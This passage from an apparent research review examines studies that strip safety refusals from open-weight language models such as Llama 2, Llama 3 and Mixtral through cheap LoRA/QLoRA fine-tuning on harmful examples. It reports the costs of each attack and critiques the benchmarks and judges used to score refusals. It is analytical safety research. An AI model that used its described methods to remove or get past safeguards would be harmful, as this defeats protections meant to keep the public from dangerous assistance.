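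Safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model, with one billion weights, was less safe on average than before. The two 8B models were about as safe as when they started. Qwen3 4B started with a high rate of harmful answers, 27.0 percent, which fell to 8.5 percent in the version that did best at mathematics. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why the recovery happens.

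Qi and colleagues stopped their main runs after one pass, when the rate may have been at its highest. That timing can explain only part of the discrepancy, because their own longer runs on Llama 2-Chat lowered the rate by just three points. Differences in the models, the training data and the judge could account for the rest.

The Canadian study also shows that scoring errors can look like a loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen3 4B appeared to give harmful answers 48.7 percent of the time. The researchers read the answers of models trained on this task and found that many were a single letter. The models had learned to reply "A" or "C" to everything, and Llama Guard had marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Even with coherent answers, the result depended on the test. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was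 safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

*DataRx* (2026) disputes an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by training it for a specific task. It found that the outcome varied with the training configuration, as Qi and colleagues also found in 2023. Together, these studies suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but that nobody can predict by how much for a given model and dataset. A developer has to test the finished model and read some of its answers.

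Deliberately removing refusals has not become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on their 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against attack. For every model, at least one kind raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1 while largely preserving general ability.

### What the two groups concluded

Yang and colleagues support the open release of models. They argue that if researchers do not discuss the weakness in public, malicious users can exploit it in secret, and they suspect that some already had. They ask for stronger safeguards, such as cleaner training data and models that break when someone retrains them for harm, but do not test any. Their position is consistent if such safeguards are achievable, but the paper does not consider that its results would otherwise be an argument for keeping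 capable models closed.

Qi and colleagues drew their conclusions about fine-tuning in general, including fine-tuning of hosted models. American legislators were then discussing licences that would require developers to test a model before release. The researchers objected that customers may change the model after it has been tested. They also asked who is liable when a developer installs refusals, a customer removes them, on purpose or not, and the altered model causes harm. They thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time.

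In the January 2024 policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues wrote that safeguards were as easy and cheap to get around in closed models as in open ones if the company offered fine-tuning. They therefore advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the models are open or closed. They also wanted companies to warn customers that fine-tuning may remove refusals, and to share tools for restoring them.

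The comparison is fair on price, and at $0.20 the hosted model may even have been the cheaper target, but it is less fair on how a company can respond. A company that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the data, test the result and refuse to serve it, and Henderson and colleagues accept that closed models may prove easier to defend for this reason. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack before publishing it so that the company could change its service. Meta could not change copies of Llama 2-Chat that people had already downloaded.

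## The BadLlama series from Palisade Research

Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues tested how few examples it takes to break a model's refusals. The other two papers from October 2023 reported the total cost of removing refusals. Both came out of work with Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI, and a third paper followed in July 2024. In those nine months, the stated cost for a 70-billion-weight Llama model fell from under $200 to under $2.50.

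The Palisade researchers thought developers should not publish the weights of very capable models, so they wanted to show that refusals are cheap to remove. This gave them a reason to favour low cost figures. But Yang and colleagues, who support open release, removed refusals with far fewer examples than either of the first two Palisade papers used, so the group's opinions probably do not explain the low costs.

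### A false start with Alpaca

The work began in the summer of 2023 in a training programme for new AI safety researchers, with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade as mentor. The researchers started with Alpaca 7B, which a Stanford group had made by fine-tuning Meta's original LLaMA model to follow instructions. They expected that training Alpaca to behave like a base model again would restore the wider range of behaviour that base models have and stop it from refusing.

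They did this by adding a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty to the loss. The penalty compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they diverge. Meta had used such a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep Llama 2-Chat close to its starting behaviour. In the Alpaca experiment, the penalty pulled the model back towards how it had behaved before it was trained as an assistant.

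A run cost about $50, but the results depended heavily on the training settings. The quality of the answers varied a great deal, and the altered model often got stuck repeating a phrase. Even a perfect run would have removed much of the model's assistant behavior along with its refusals. Like any base model, the altered Alpaca provided information only in response to careful wording.

On 18 July 2023, Meta released the Llama 2 base models together with the chat models, which surprised the researchers, who had expected only the chat models. There was now no reason to spend $50 turning a chat model back into a base model, because the base model was free to download. The researchers instead took the chat model, which was already a useful assistant, and trained it directly to answer the requests it had refused.

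### BadLlama 13B

By October 2023 the group had made five BadLlama models: one 70B, two 13B and two 7B. It labelled the 70B and one model of each smaller size as LoRA versions. Gade et al. and Volkov disagree about how the group trained BadLlama, but each may be right about a different 13B model.

Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama 13B with the original Llama 2-Chat 13B and with WizardLM-uncensored, a public 13B model that its developers had trained without refusals. At the time it ranked highest among the uncensored models of its kind on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. All three models received the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set. A search for stock refusal phrases produced these refusal rates, in percent, when each model had one, two or three tries at every instruction:

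| Model | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03 | 98.84 | 98.65 |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26 | 5.00 | 2.11 |
| BadLlama 13B | 2.11 | 0.38 | 0 |

On a single try, the original model refused 515 times, WizardLM-uncensored 69 times and BadLlama 11 times. Asking again hardly changed the original model's behaviour, but it removed most of the other two models' remaining refusals. With up to three tries, WizardLM-uncensored gave no more refusals than BadLlama did with one.

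Anyone could already download a model that answered 87 percent of the same instructions at the first attempt, so BadLlama was less of a new danger than it looks next to Llama 2-Chat. BadLlama's advantage over the public model was larger on a second test, RefusalBench, which the group wrote because it found AdvBench repetitive. RefusalBench has 783 prompts in seven categories of misuse.

Three contractors read every answer to the RefusalBench prompts and decided whether the model had refused. The researchers shuffled the answers, and the contractors did not know which model had written each one. The researchers settled the 3 percent of cases in which the contractors disagreed. Llama 2-Chat refused almost everything. WizardLM-uncensored followed between 60 and 80 percent of the instructions, depending on the category. BadLlama followed 99.5 percent in most categories and about 90 percent in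 hate speech, its lowest category.

A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, by answering a slightly different, milder one. To catch this, a single evaluator scored each answer's usefulness as 0, 0.5 or 1. BadLlama's averages fell between "moderately" and "very" helpful, WizardLM-uncensored's were about moderate, and Llama 2-Chat's were near zero. When a contractor ranked the three models' answers to each prompt, BadLlama ranked highest in every category except hate speech. These ratings depend on one person's judgement, so they are weaker evidence than the count of refusals, on which three people nearly always agreed.

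On eight common ability tests, BadLlama scored slightly below Llama 2-Chat on most and slightly above it on one, a set of elementary science questions. Gade and colleagues describe the two models as broadly similar, which matches what Yang and colleagues had found for the same 13B model a few weeks earlier.

### Two hundred dollars and five million

Gade and colleagues use a rate of $1.50 per GPU hour, at which $200 would pay for at most 133 hours of training. The group's own estimate at the end of the summer was about $160, or 107 hours. Both figures are roughly consistent with the tens of hours that Volkov reports from private communication with the group, especially if some of the money was spent on runs other than the final one.

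The paper compares this cost with that of making Llama 2. At the same rate, Meta's 3,311,616 GPU hours of pre-training come to $4,967,424, or about 25,000 times $200. This overstates the contrast, because the hours cover the whole Llama 2 family and the group altered only the 13B model. Pre-training that model took 368,640 hours, or $552,960, which is still about 2,800 times the cost of removing the refusals. Neither figure includes staff, data or post-training, so Meta's real costs were higher.

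The ratio is a poor measure of how weak the refusals were, because fine-tuning for any purpose costs a tiny fraction of pre-training. It does show that someone with bad intentions can use a model they could never have afforded to make, because Meta has already paid for the pre-training. Comparing the $200 with what Meta spent on safety training would be more useful for judging the refusals, but Gade and colleagues have no figure for that.

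### Llama 2-Chat 70B on one GPU

The 70B model mattered more than the smaller ones because the group found, in informal use, that its answers were more relevant and better reasoned. In one ten-step plan from the smallest altered model, two steps had the same title.

Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned all three model sizes with LoRA on 8-bit weights, using one GPU. Their $200 limit covered GPU rental and training data generated by language models. One engineer did most of the work. The 70B model refused nearly all of the 520 AdvBench instructions before fine-tuning and 5 of them, just under 1 percent, afterwards.

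The researchers also tested whether a simple prompting trick would work as well as fine-tuning. With the trick, the original models still refused between 35 and 55 percent of the instructions, depending on size, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none. Fine-tuning was therefore much more reliable than this trick, although the comparison does not cover the more elaborate prompts that other people had found by then.

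Fine-tuning did not lower the 70B model's scores on the two tests of general ability that Lermen and colleagues ran. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. These differences are too small to count as improvements, but the scores rule out serious damage to the knowledge and common sense that the tests measure. Neither test requires a model to write a long answer.

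### Two versions of the same count

The group published the 70B result in October 2023 and a revised paper in 2024. The altered model's 5 refusals on AdvBench and its two ability scores stayed the same, but the RefusalBench counts changed:

| Refusals on 783 prompts | October 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2-Chat 70B | 618 (78.9%) | 744 (95.0%) |
| Altered 70B model | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.6%) |

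For the revised paper, a person read all of the altered model's answers, and the researchers added the refusals that their automatic search for stock phrases had missed. This probably explains the small rise in the model's refusals. The correction made the researchers' own result look slightly weaker, which is a point in favour of the revision.

Lermen and colleagues do not explain the much larger rise for the original model. Human reading of the answers cannot account for it, because they say they did this only for their own model. Nor can a longer list of phrases, since both versions print the same list. They may have generated new answers or corrected a fault in the search, but they should have explained a change of 126 refusals. The main finding holds with either count, since the model went from refusing at least three quarters of the prompts to refusing fewer than one in a hundred.

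The revised paper also has an eighth category, with 103 prompts about copyright, many of them fairly harmless. The researchers added it after the training, and the training data contained nothing similar. Including these prompts raised the altered model's refusal rate from 0.6 to 1.9 percent, or about 17 refusals in 886 prompts. About 12 of those were in the new category, so the model still refused about one copyright prompt in nine. The training therefore carried over to a subject it had not covered, but less completely. Yang and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test, with three whole categories held back.

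Lermen and colleagues also added Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its weights. They stored the weights at 4 bits instead of 8. Refusals fell on this model too, so the method did not depend on anything specific to Meta's models or safety training. MMLU dropped from 0.683 to 0.676 and HellaSwag from 0.859 to 0.853. According to Volkov, the run took tens of minutes.

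### Thousands of examples, withheld

Neither 2023 paper states how many examples the group trained on. Volkov disclosed in July 2024 that the first BadLlama used about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs and the later work used about 5,000 of higher quality. Yang and colleagues had used 100 pairs, and Qi and colleagues as few as ten.

The Palisade results show what a modest budget can achieve when no one is trying to minimise spending. They don't show that a handful of examples is enough to remove refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 pairs nearly eliminated refusals in the same 13B model, which suggests that most of Palisade's 18,000 were unnecessary for that purpose, though they may have made the answers more useful. No one has tested this on Palisade's own data, so the $200 is best understood as an upper limit that reflects one group's choices, rather than the typical cost in 2023.

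Nobody outside the group can run that test, because Lermen and colleagues did not release the altered weights, the data or the exact method. They withheld the weights and took steps to prevent their theft because someone might use the model directly. They withheld the data and training details because someone might repeat the work. They thought the basic idea, the cost and the results would be enough to convince readers, and they accepted that publishing even these might inspire imitators. They did offer the RefusalBench questions to people who asked.

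Because of these precautions, outsiders cannot check the cost, repeat the training or find out why the count of refusals changed between versions. This hardly matters for the central claim, since Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues independently reached the same result with different data. It matters more for the dollar figures, because the only evidence for them is the group's word.

It is less clear how much harm the secrecy prevented. LoRA and supervised fine-tuning were public and widely used, and other people had already published Llama 2 models that answered most harmful requests. The group cited those models to argue that its own work added little direct risk. Their availability also means that withholding the weights did little to protect the public, at least at the 13B size. The case for caution was better at 70B, because the altered model was built on the strongest open-weight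 chat model of the time.

### Llama 3 in minutes

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and the third paper in the series is dated 1 July. Volkov used QLoRA, by then a standard method, to remove refusals from Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes on one GPU, for less than $0.50. The 70B model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The 8B run took half an hour on a slower GPU that a cloud service provides for free.

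Volkov also tried two newer methods. One trains a small correction to the signals that pass between the model's layers, using 10 to 30 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA. The other edits the model without any training. He says that such methods cut computing time three to five times, and gives one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. The 8B time is down fivefold from 5 minutes, but the 70B time is down only a third from 45 minutes. All three methods can produce an adapter smaller than 100 MB, and if many people share one, the cost per user is close to zero.

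Volkov tested the models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer attempted the request. In the six categories other than copyright, the original 8B model attempted 0 to 23 percent of requests, depending on the category, and the QLoRA version attempted 86 to 97 percent. For the 70B model, the range rose from 6–40 percent to 91–100 percent.

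On copyright, by contrast, success fell from 27 to 17 percent for the 8B model and stayed at about a third for the 70B. HarmBench counts a copyright request as successful only if the model reproduces the protected text, whereas an attempt is enough in other categories. Removing refusals does not enable a model to reproduce song lyrics it has not memorised.

The effect on ability was less uniform than in the earlier papers. These are the scores, in percent, before and after QLoRA:

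| Test | 8B before → after | 70B before → after |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 62.58 → 61.84 | 73.59 → 71.65 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 82.15 → 80.65 | 84.78 → 85.41 |
| Knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 58.04 → 57.47 | 72.25 → 74.26 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 50.06 → 47.53 | 59.87 → 59.37 |
| Common-sense reasoning (WinoGrande) | 68.21 → 72.70 | 77.51 → 77.96 |
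| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.95 → 67.64 | 91.57 → 86.99 |

Volkov calls the losses minimal, which is fair for five of the six tests. On the sixth, the GSM8K mathematics test, the 8B model lost 8.3 points and the 70B model lost 4.6. GSM8K problems take several steps of written working, while the other tests are mostly multiple choice. The 2023 papers relied on multiple-choice tests, so they could have missed a loss that shows up in longer work.

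These scores are rough, however, because Volkov saved time by using shortened tests that estimate the full score from a small number of questions. The original 8B model scores 58 on the shortened MMLU, but elsewhere in the paper he puts Llama 3 8B at about 68 on the full test. The 8B model's gain of 4.5 points in common-sense reasoning also looks like noise, since nothing in the training should have produced it. Some real loss in mathematics is still likely, though its size is uncertain, because the 8B model's score fell under all three methods and the 70B model's fell under both methods that involve training.

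### How fast the price fell

Volkov sums up the trend as hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the drop to better algorithms. He estimated the 2022 figure by taking the 24 GPU hours that the Stanford group needed to train Alpaca 7B and scaling them up to a 65-billion-weight model, which gives 24 × 65 / 7, or about 223 hours. But Alpaca dates from 2023, and its training taught a base model to follow instructions, which is a different task from removing refusals.

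The trend also compares models of similar ability rather than similar size. LLaMA 65B and Llama 3 8B both score about 68 on MMLU, although Llama 3 8B has an eighth as many weights. Much of the saving therefore comes from Meta fitting the same ability into a smaller model, rather than from better ways of removing refusals. This makes no difference to someone who only wants a model of a certain ability.

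The series itself gives a cleaner comparison:

| Model altered | When published | GPU time | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 2023 | Not stated | About $50 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | October 2023 | Tens of hours | Under $200 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | October 2023 | Not stated | Under $200, including data |
| Llama 3 8B | July 2024 | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | July 2024 | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 |

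The two 70B runs are the most alike, since both used LoRA on a single GPU. Between them, the reported cost fell by a factor of 80. The real fall was probably smaller, because the 2023 figure is a round upper limit that includes the cost of making the data, while the 2024 runs had no data cost because they reused data from the earlier papers.

Stanford's institute for AI (HAI) gives a cost of $0.20 for Qi and colleagues' run on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was OpenAI's charge for fine-tuning on its own machines, not a price for computing time, and the customer did not receive the model's weights, so the figure does not belong in this comparison.

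### What the prices leave out

All these figures cover a successful run and sometimes the data for it, but none includes wages. The engineer who did most of the work on the 70B model would have earned $200 in a day or less at ordinary American rates, so labour was almost certainly the largest cost of the 2023 work. The figures also exclude pay for the three contractors who read the RefusalBench answers, though someone who only wanted the model could skip that step.

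The cost would still be low if the omitted failed runs were counted. At Volkov's prices, 40 attempts, the number that Hossain and colleagues made for each pairing of model and method, would cost at most $20 on the 8B model and $100 on the 70B. A careless beginner could waste more, but would be unlikely to spend thousands.

Data can cost more than training. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a project that trained over 40,000 small adapters, none of them meant to remove refusals. Training an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model took about 42 seconds and cost 2.4 cents on an H100 at $2 an hour. The H100 is a faster GPU than the one used in the 2024 Palisade runs. The price per adapter excludes the cost of generating the training text, about $120 for one of the project's two tasks, because many runs shared the same text. Anyone removing refusals can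 likewise reuse a dataset on each new model, as Volkov did.

The largest cost left out is the hardware to run the finished model. Removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B took one large GPU, and running the model at 8 bits also takes one. At $1.50 an hour, a month of continuous use costs about $1,080, more than five times the stated cost of removing the refusals. The original model costs the same to run, so removing the refusals adds little to the cost of using a large open-weight model. The running cost deters only people who could not have run the original either.

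### Prices for the larger models of 2026

Volkov expected a further reduction of two to ten times in 2025. It is difficult to tell whether this happened, because researchers have since moved on to bigger models and seldom report costs in the same way. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) spent about $9 on weakening the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about $25 on Google's Gemma 4 31B, including data. gpt-oss-120b cost less despite being larger, probably because it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

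Both prices are above Volkov's $2.50 and far below the $200 of 2023. Removal has not necessarily become more expensive since Volkov's work, because these prices cover data as well as training, and the models are different. The prices do suggest that cost no longer matters much, since a further tenfold fall, from $9 to 90 cents, would let very few more people afford removal.

Costs do rise for the very largest models. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. A forum post from early 2026, *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, describes two projects that used access to its weights. Renting GPUs for both cost $650, and the post's author guesses that a repeat would cost at most $150, which implies that the first attempt wasted at least $500. Such estimates are rarely published. These amounts cover more than removing refusals,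 but they give an idea of what a private person would pay to experiment on a model of this size.

Just running Kimi K2.5 took five H200 GPUs, which together cost $18 an hour. At that rate, the $150 would pay for a little over eight hours, and a month of continuous use would cost about $13,000. The model had been out for only about a month, so the author had to write most of the software from scratch. Downloading the model took between one and three and a half hours. For a trillion-weight model, the work again takes considerable skill and patience as well as money, as it did for Llama 2 in the summer of 2023.

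Open-weight models have grown further since then. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-weight class, and said it would publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At 4 bits each, 3 trillion weights take up 1,500 GB and need at least eleven H200s. Renting eleven would cost about $40 an hour at the rate paid in the Kimi K2.5 work. Most hobbyists couldn't afford to keep a private copy running at that price, but a few hours would still cost less than the GPU time and data for Llama 2-Chat 70B did in 2023.

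## What refusal rates show and what they miss

The low prices matter only if the altered models behave as researchers report, and the main evidence for that is the percentage of harmful requests they refuse. Measuring it requires a list of such requests and a rule for deciding which answers count as refusals. Volkov found 11 versions of this measurement in the literature up to mid-2024, eight of which used questions the researchers had compiled themselves. Two papers can therefore report different refusal rates for models that behave alike.

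### Four ways to score an answer

The easiest way to count refusals is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases. Lermen and colleagues searched Llama's answers for 11 phrases and Mixtral's for 23 others. Such a search ignores the rest of the answer. One phrase on the Llama list is "as an ai", which a plain search would also find in "as an aid". The paper describes searching lower-case text, yet several phrases on the list contain capital letters, and a program that lower-cased only the answers would never have matched those phrases. Such an error might explain why the original 70B model's refusal count changed between the two versions of the paper, but this is a guess.

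Qi and colleagues give examples of the keyword test making errors in both directions. One altered model explained how to attack a website and added that such attacks are illegal and unethical, and the test counted the answer as a refusal because of the disclaimer. When asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that reported no link. The test counted it as harmful because it contained no stock refusal phrase.

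Moderation classifiers, which websites use to screen posts, have a different weakness. They look for toxic or explicit wording, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a harmful answer can be neutrally worded and a toxic one can leave the request unanswered. Qi and colleagues ran three classifiers, a keyword test and their GPT-4 judge on the same answers from altered versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the percentages that each method counted as harmful:

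| Method | After 10 harmful examples | After 100 | After one pass through Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 77.0 | 90.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4 judge, score of 5 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 31.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 10.3 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Perspective | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Detoxify | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The classifiers missed nearly everything. The keyword test's result was 12 points below the judge's after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples and 13 points above it after fine-tuning on Alpaca, so readers can't correct it by subtracting a fixed error. Researchers still use keyword tests because they cost nothing. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) relies mainly on a list of 30 phrases to score about 215,000 answers, with a judge model as a check.

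Human raters understand disclaimers, but they are slow and disagree about borderline answers. In the study by Qi and colleagues, four co-authors rated answers. Their agreement on a practice set was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and rose to 0.71 after they discussed their differences. In three of the seven cases they discussed, the GPT-4 judge's written reasoning helped them agree, so their later agreement with the judge is not wholly independent evidence.

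For two raters, such as a person and a judge model, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. On the split between harmful and harmless, the GPT-4 judge and the human raters reached 0.792. If each called half the answers harmful, $p_e$ would be 0.5, and they would have agreed on about 90 percent of answers. On the full five-point scale, kappa was only 0.539. The harmfulness rate counts only scores of 5, so it depends on the line between 4 and 5, which the 0.792 does not test. The answers also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, not from Llama.

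### How far to trust a judge model

A judge model can assess an answer in the context of the request, but it tends to overrate answers that merely look harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared several scoring methods with five paid raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword test scored answers 0.48 too high on average. A GPT-4 judge, probably the one from Qi and colleagues, was 0.21 too high, OpenAI's moderation tool was 0.16 too low, and HarmBench's classifier was only 0.01 too high. Most of the answers came from prompting tricks, which often produce vague or garbled text. Judges probably overrate answers less often when a fine-tuned model is answering a plain question.

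*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for judge models. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge model had classed as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them, about 22 percent, to be harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance. But the selection excluded every answer that the first judge had classed as safe, including most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt judges on borderline answers, but not on every answer. The study also did not test models with altered weights.

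Judges are also weaker on some subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they identify violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Tailored financial advice is one of the 11 categories in the test by Qi and colleagues.

A before-and-after comparison has a further problem, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes as well as what it will answer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a change of style alone could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out the consequence:

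$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if the judge catches 76 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, while the figures for the second model are 90 and 30 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues write about prompting attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to a model before and after fine-tuning. Such differences in the judge's errors cannot plausibly explain a rise from 0 to 98.5 percent, but they could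 explain many of the smaller differences between methods or models.

### AdvBench and RefusalBench

A refusal rate also depends on the questions asked. According to Souly and colleagues, a language model wrote the 520 instructions in AdvBench, and they are repetitive. Lermen and colleagues found 24 slight variations of one question about building a bomb, 19 instructions that mention insider trading and 17 that mention a government database. They also found that the benchmark does not focus on several large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons.

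RefusalBench was built from a few handwritten seed questions in each category of misuse, and GPT-4 wrote ten similar questions from every seed. The seven main categories have between 100 and 143 questions each, on subjects such as hate, harassment, misinformation and hacking. Only 7 of the 783 questions mention a bomb. But at ten new questions per seed, the set must come from 70 to 80 seeds, so RefusalBench also consists of families of similar questions.

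Both tests give every question the same weight, whether it asks for an insult or a weapon. Some test sets include questions that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" questions from another set and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions.

The altered 70B model's 5 refusals on AdvBench come to 0.96 percent. Lermen and colleagues give no margin of error, but a standard formula, the Wilson interval, supplies one:

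$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 5/520$, $n = 520$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.2 percent. For the 5 refusals in 783 on RefusalBench, it runs from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, so the two results are consistent with the same underlying rate. Even zero refusals in 520 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes the questions are independent, and near-duplicates are not.

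Refusal rates also depend on how many times each request is tried. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 AdvBench requests to the unaltered Llama 2-Chat 7B, 100 times each. Every request produced at least one answer without a refusal phrase. By the stricter standard of a judge model, half the requests succeeded, although some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated. If each answer has a 0.7 percent chance of being harmful, 100 tries will produce at least one harmful answer about half the time. A test with one try per request therefore understates what a persistent user can get from the original model and overstates how much fine-tuning changes that.

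### One model at 80.0 and 98.5 percent

After training on 100 examples, Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 98.5 percent in the test by Yang and colleagues and 80.0 percent in the one by Qi and colleagues. With 200 and 330 questions, the gap is too large to be chance, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Yang and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 200, in three categories left out of the training | 330, in 11 categories |
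| What counts | Any answer that is not a refusal | Only answers with the worst score, 5 |
| Who decides | Simple rules, then people | GPT-4 |
| Answers per question | Three, averaged | One |
| Training data | Answers written by a language model | Conversations from human red-teaming |
| Passes through the data | 25 | 5 |

The number of passes alone is not enough to tell which group trained more, because the groups also used different numbers of examples per weight update.

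Qi and colleagues also tested their altered model on the AdvBench questions and scored the answers by keywords, which raised its score to 95.6 percent. The weights were the same, so the new questions and scoring rule alone added 15.6 points, most of the 18.5-point gap. Both changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. There is also no fixed conversion between the two tests, since the score of the GPT-3.5 Turbo version trained on 100 harmful examples fell from 91.8 to 85.0 percent.

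The scoring rule seems to matter a good deal. Qi and colleagues report an average score of 4.54 for the altered Llama on their own 330 questions. The 80 percent of answers that scored 5 contribute 4.00 of this, which leaves 0.54 for the other 20 percent, an average of 2.7 each. At most about 9 percent of all answers could have scored 1, the score for a plain refusal, and only if the rest of that 20 percent had scored 4. If Qi and colleagues had counted everything but plain refusals, as Yang and colleagues did, their figure would probably have been around 90 percent rather than 80.

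Both experiments show that 100 examples removed most of the model's refusals, because each group ran its own test before and after training and the starting score was nearly zero. They do not show that one training set worked better than the other, or that longer training explains the difference. Finding out would require running both altered models on the same questions and scoring them the same way.

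### Complying and helping

"The refusals are gone" can mean that the model no longer declines, that its answers are usable, or that they give real help with serious harm. The 2023 papers have strong evidence that the models stopped declining, some evidence that the answers were usable and none that they gave real help:

| Study | No longer refuses | Usable answers | Real help with serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
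| Yang and colleagues | Tested | Two people graded how harmful the answers were | Not tested |
| Qi and colleagues | Tested with a keyword search, and as part of the judge's score | A score of 5 required fulfilling the request | Not tested |
| Lermen and colleagues | Tested | Printed samples only | Not tested |
| Gade and colleagues | Tested | One person scored usefulness | Not tested |

None of these studies had experts check whether the harmful answers were correct. To test whether a model really helps, researchers would have to watch people attempt a task with and without it. Volkov acknowledges that his measure records "an attempt to reply, not the quality of reply", so a model that produced gibberish could score well on it.

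StrongREJECT, the scoring method that Souly and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to measure quality too. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and grades it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The grades are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer rated 3 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375, but it would get full marks on a keyword test. Hossain and colleagues used a scale with the same three parts for their 21 models.

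Keyword matching and a judge can give very different success rates for the same attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an old trick, translating a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 percent by keyword matching but 2.7 percent according to a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions. In a sample of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. Fine-tuned models answer ordinary English questions, so their scores should not fall this far.

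Even a high StrongREJECT score does not show that a model gave real help, because an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Souly and colleagues also deliberately chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. Answers to these questions are easy to check and safe to publish, but they can't show whether a model offers anything hard to find elsewhere.

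Newer methods try to catch answers that sound right but are not. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) scores correctness by comparing each answer with a reference answer. In its example, a request about physical assault drew an answer about assault on the internet, which should count as a failure. The reference answers come from language models, however, so they can contain the same mistakes. *JailMeter* (2026) collects evidence from the answer before judging it, and was tested on 330 answers that were not refusals, since non-refusals are the hard cases. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses a looser definition. It separates harmful answers from harmless and incoherent ones, but counts an attempt to answer as harmful even when it helps little.

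### Why multiple-choice scores are weak evidence

The claim that altered models keep their abilities is based largely on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, Yang and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option, so the model did not have to write anything. Such a test shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, but a model could pass it and still write code that does not run or stop following a long set of instructions halfway through.

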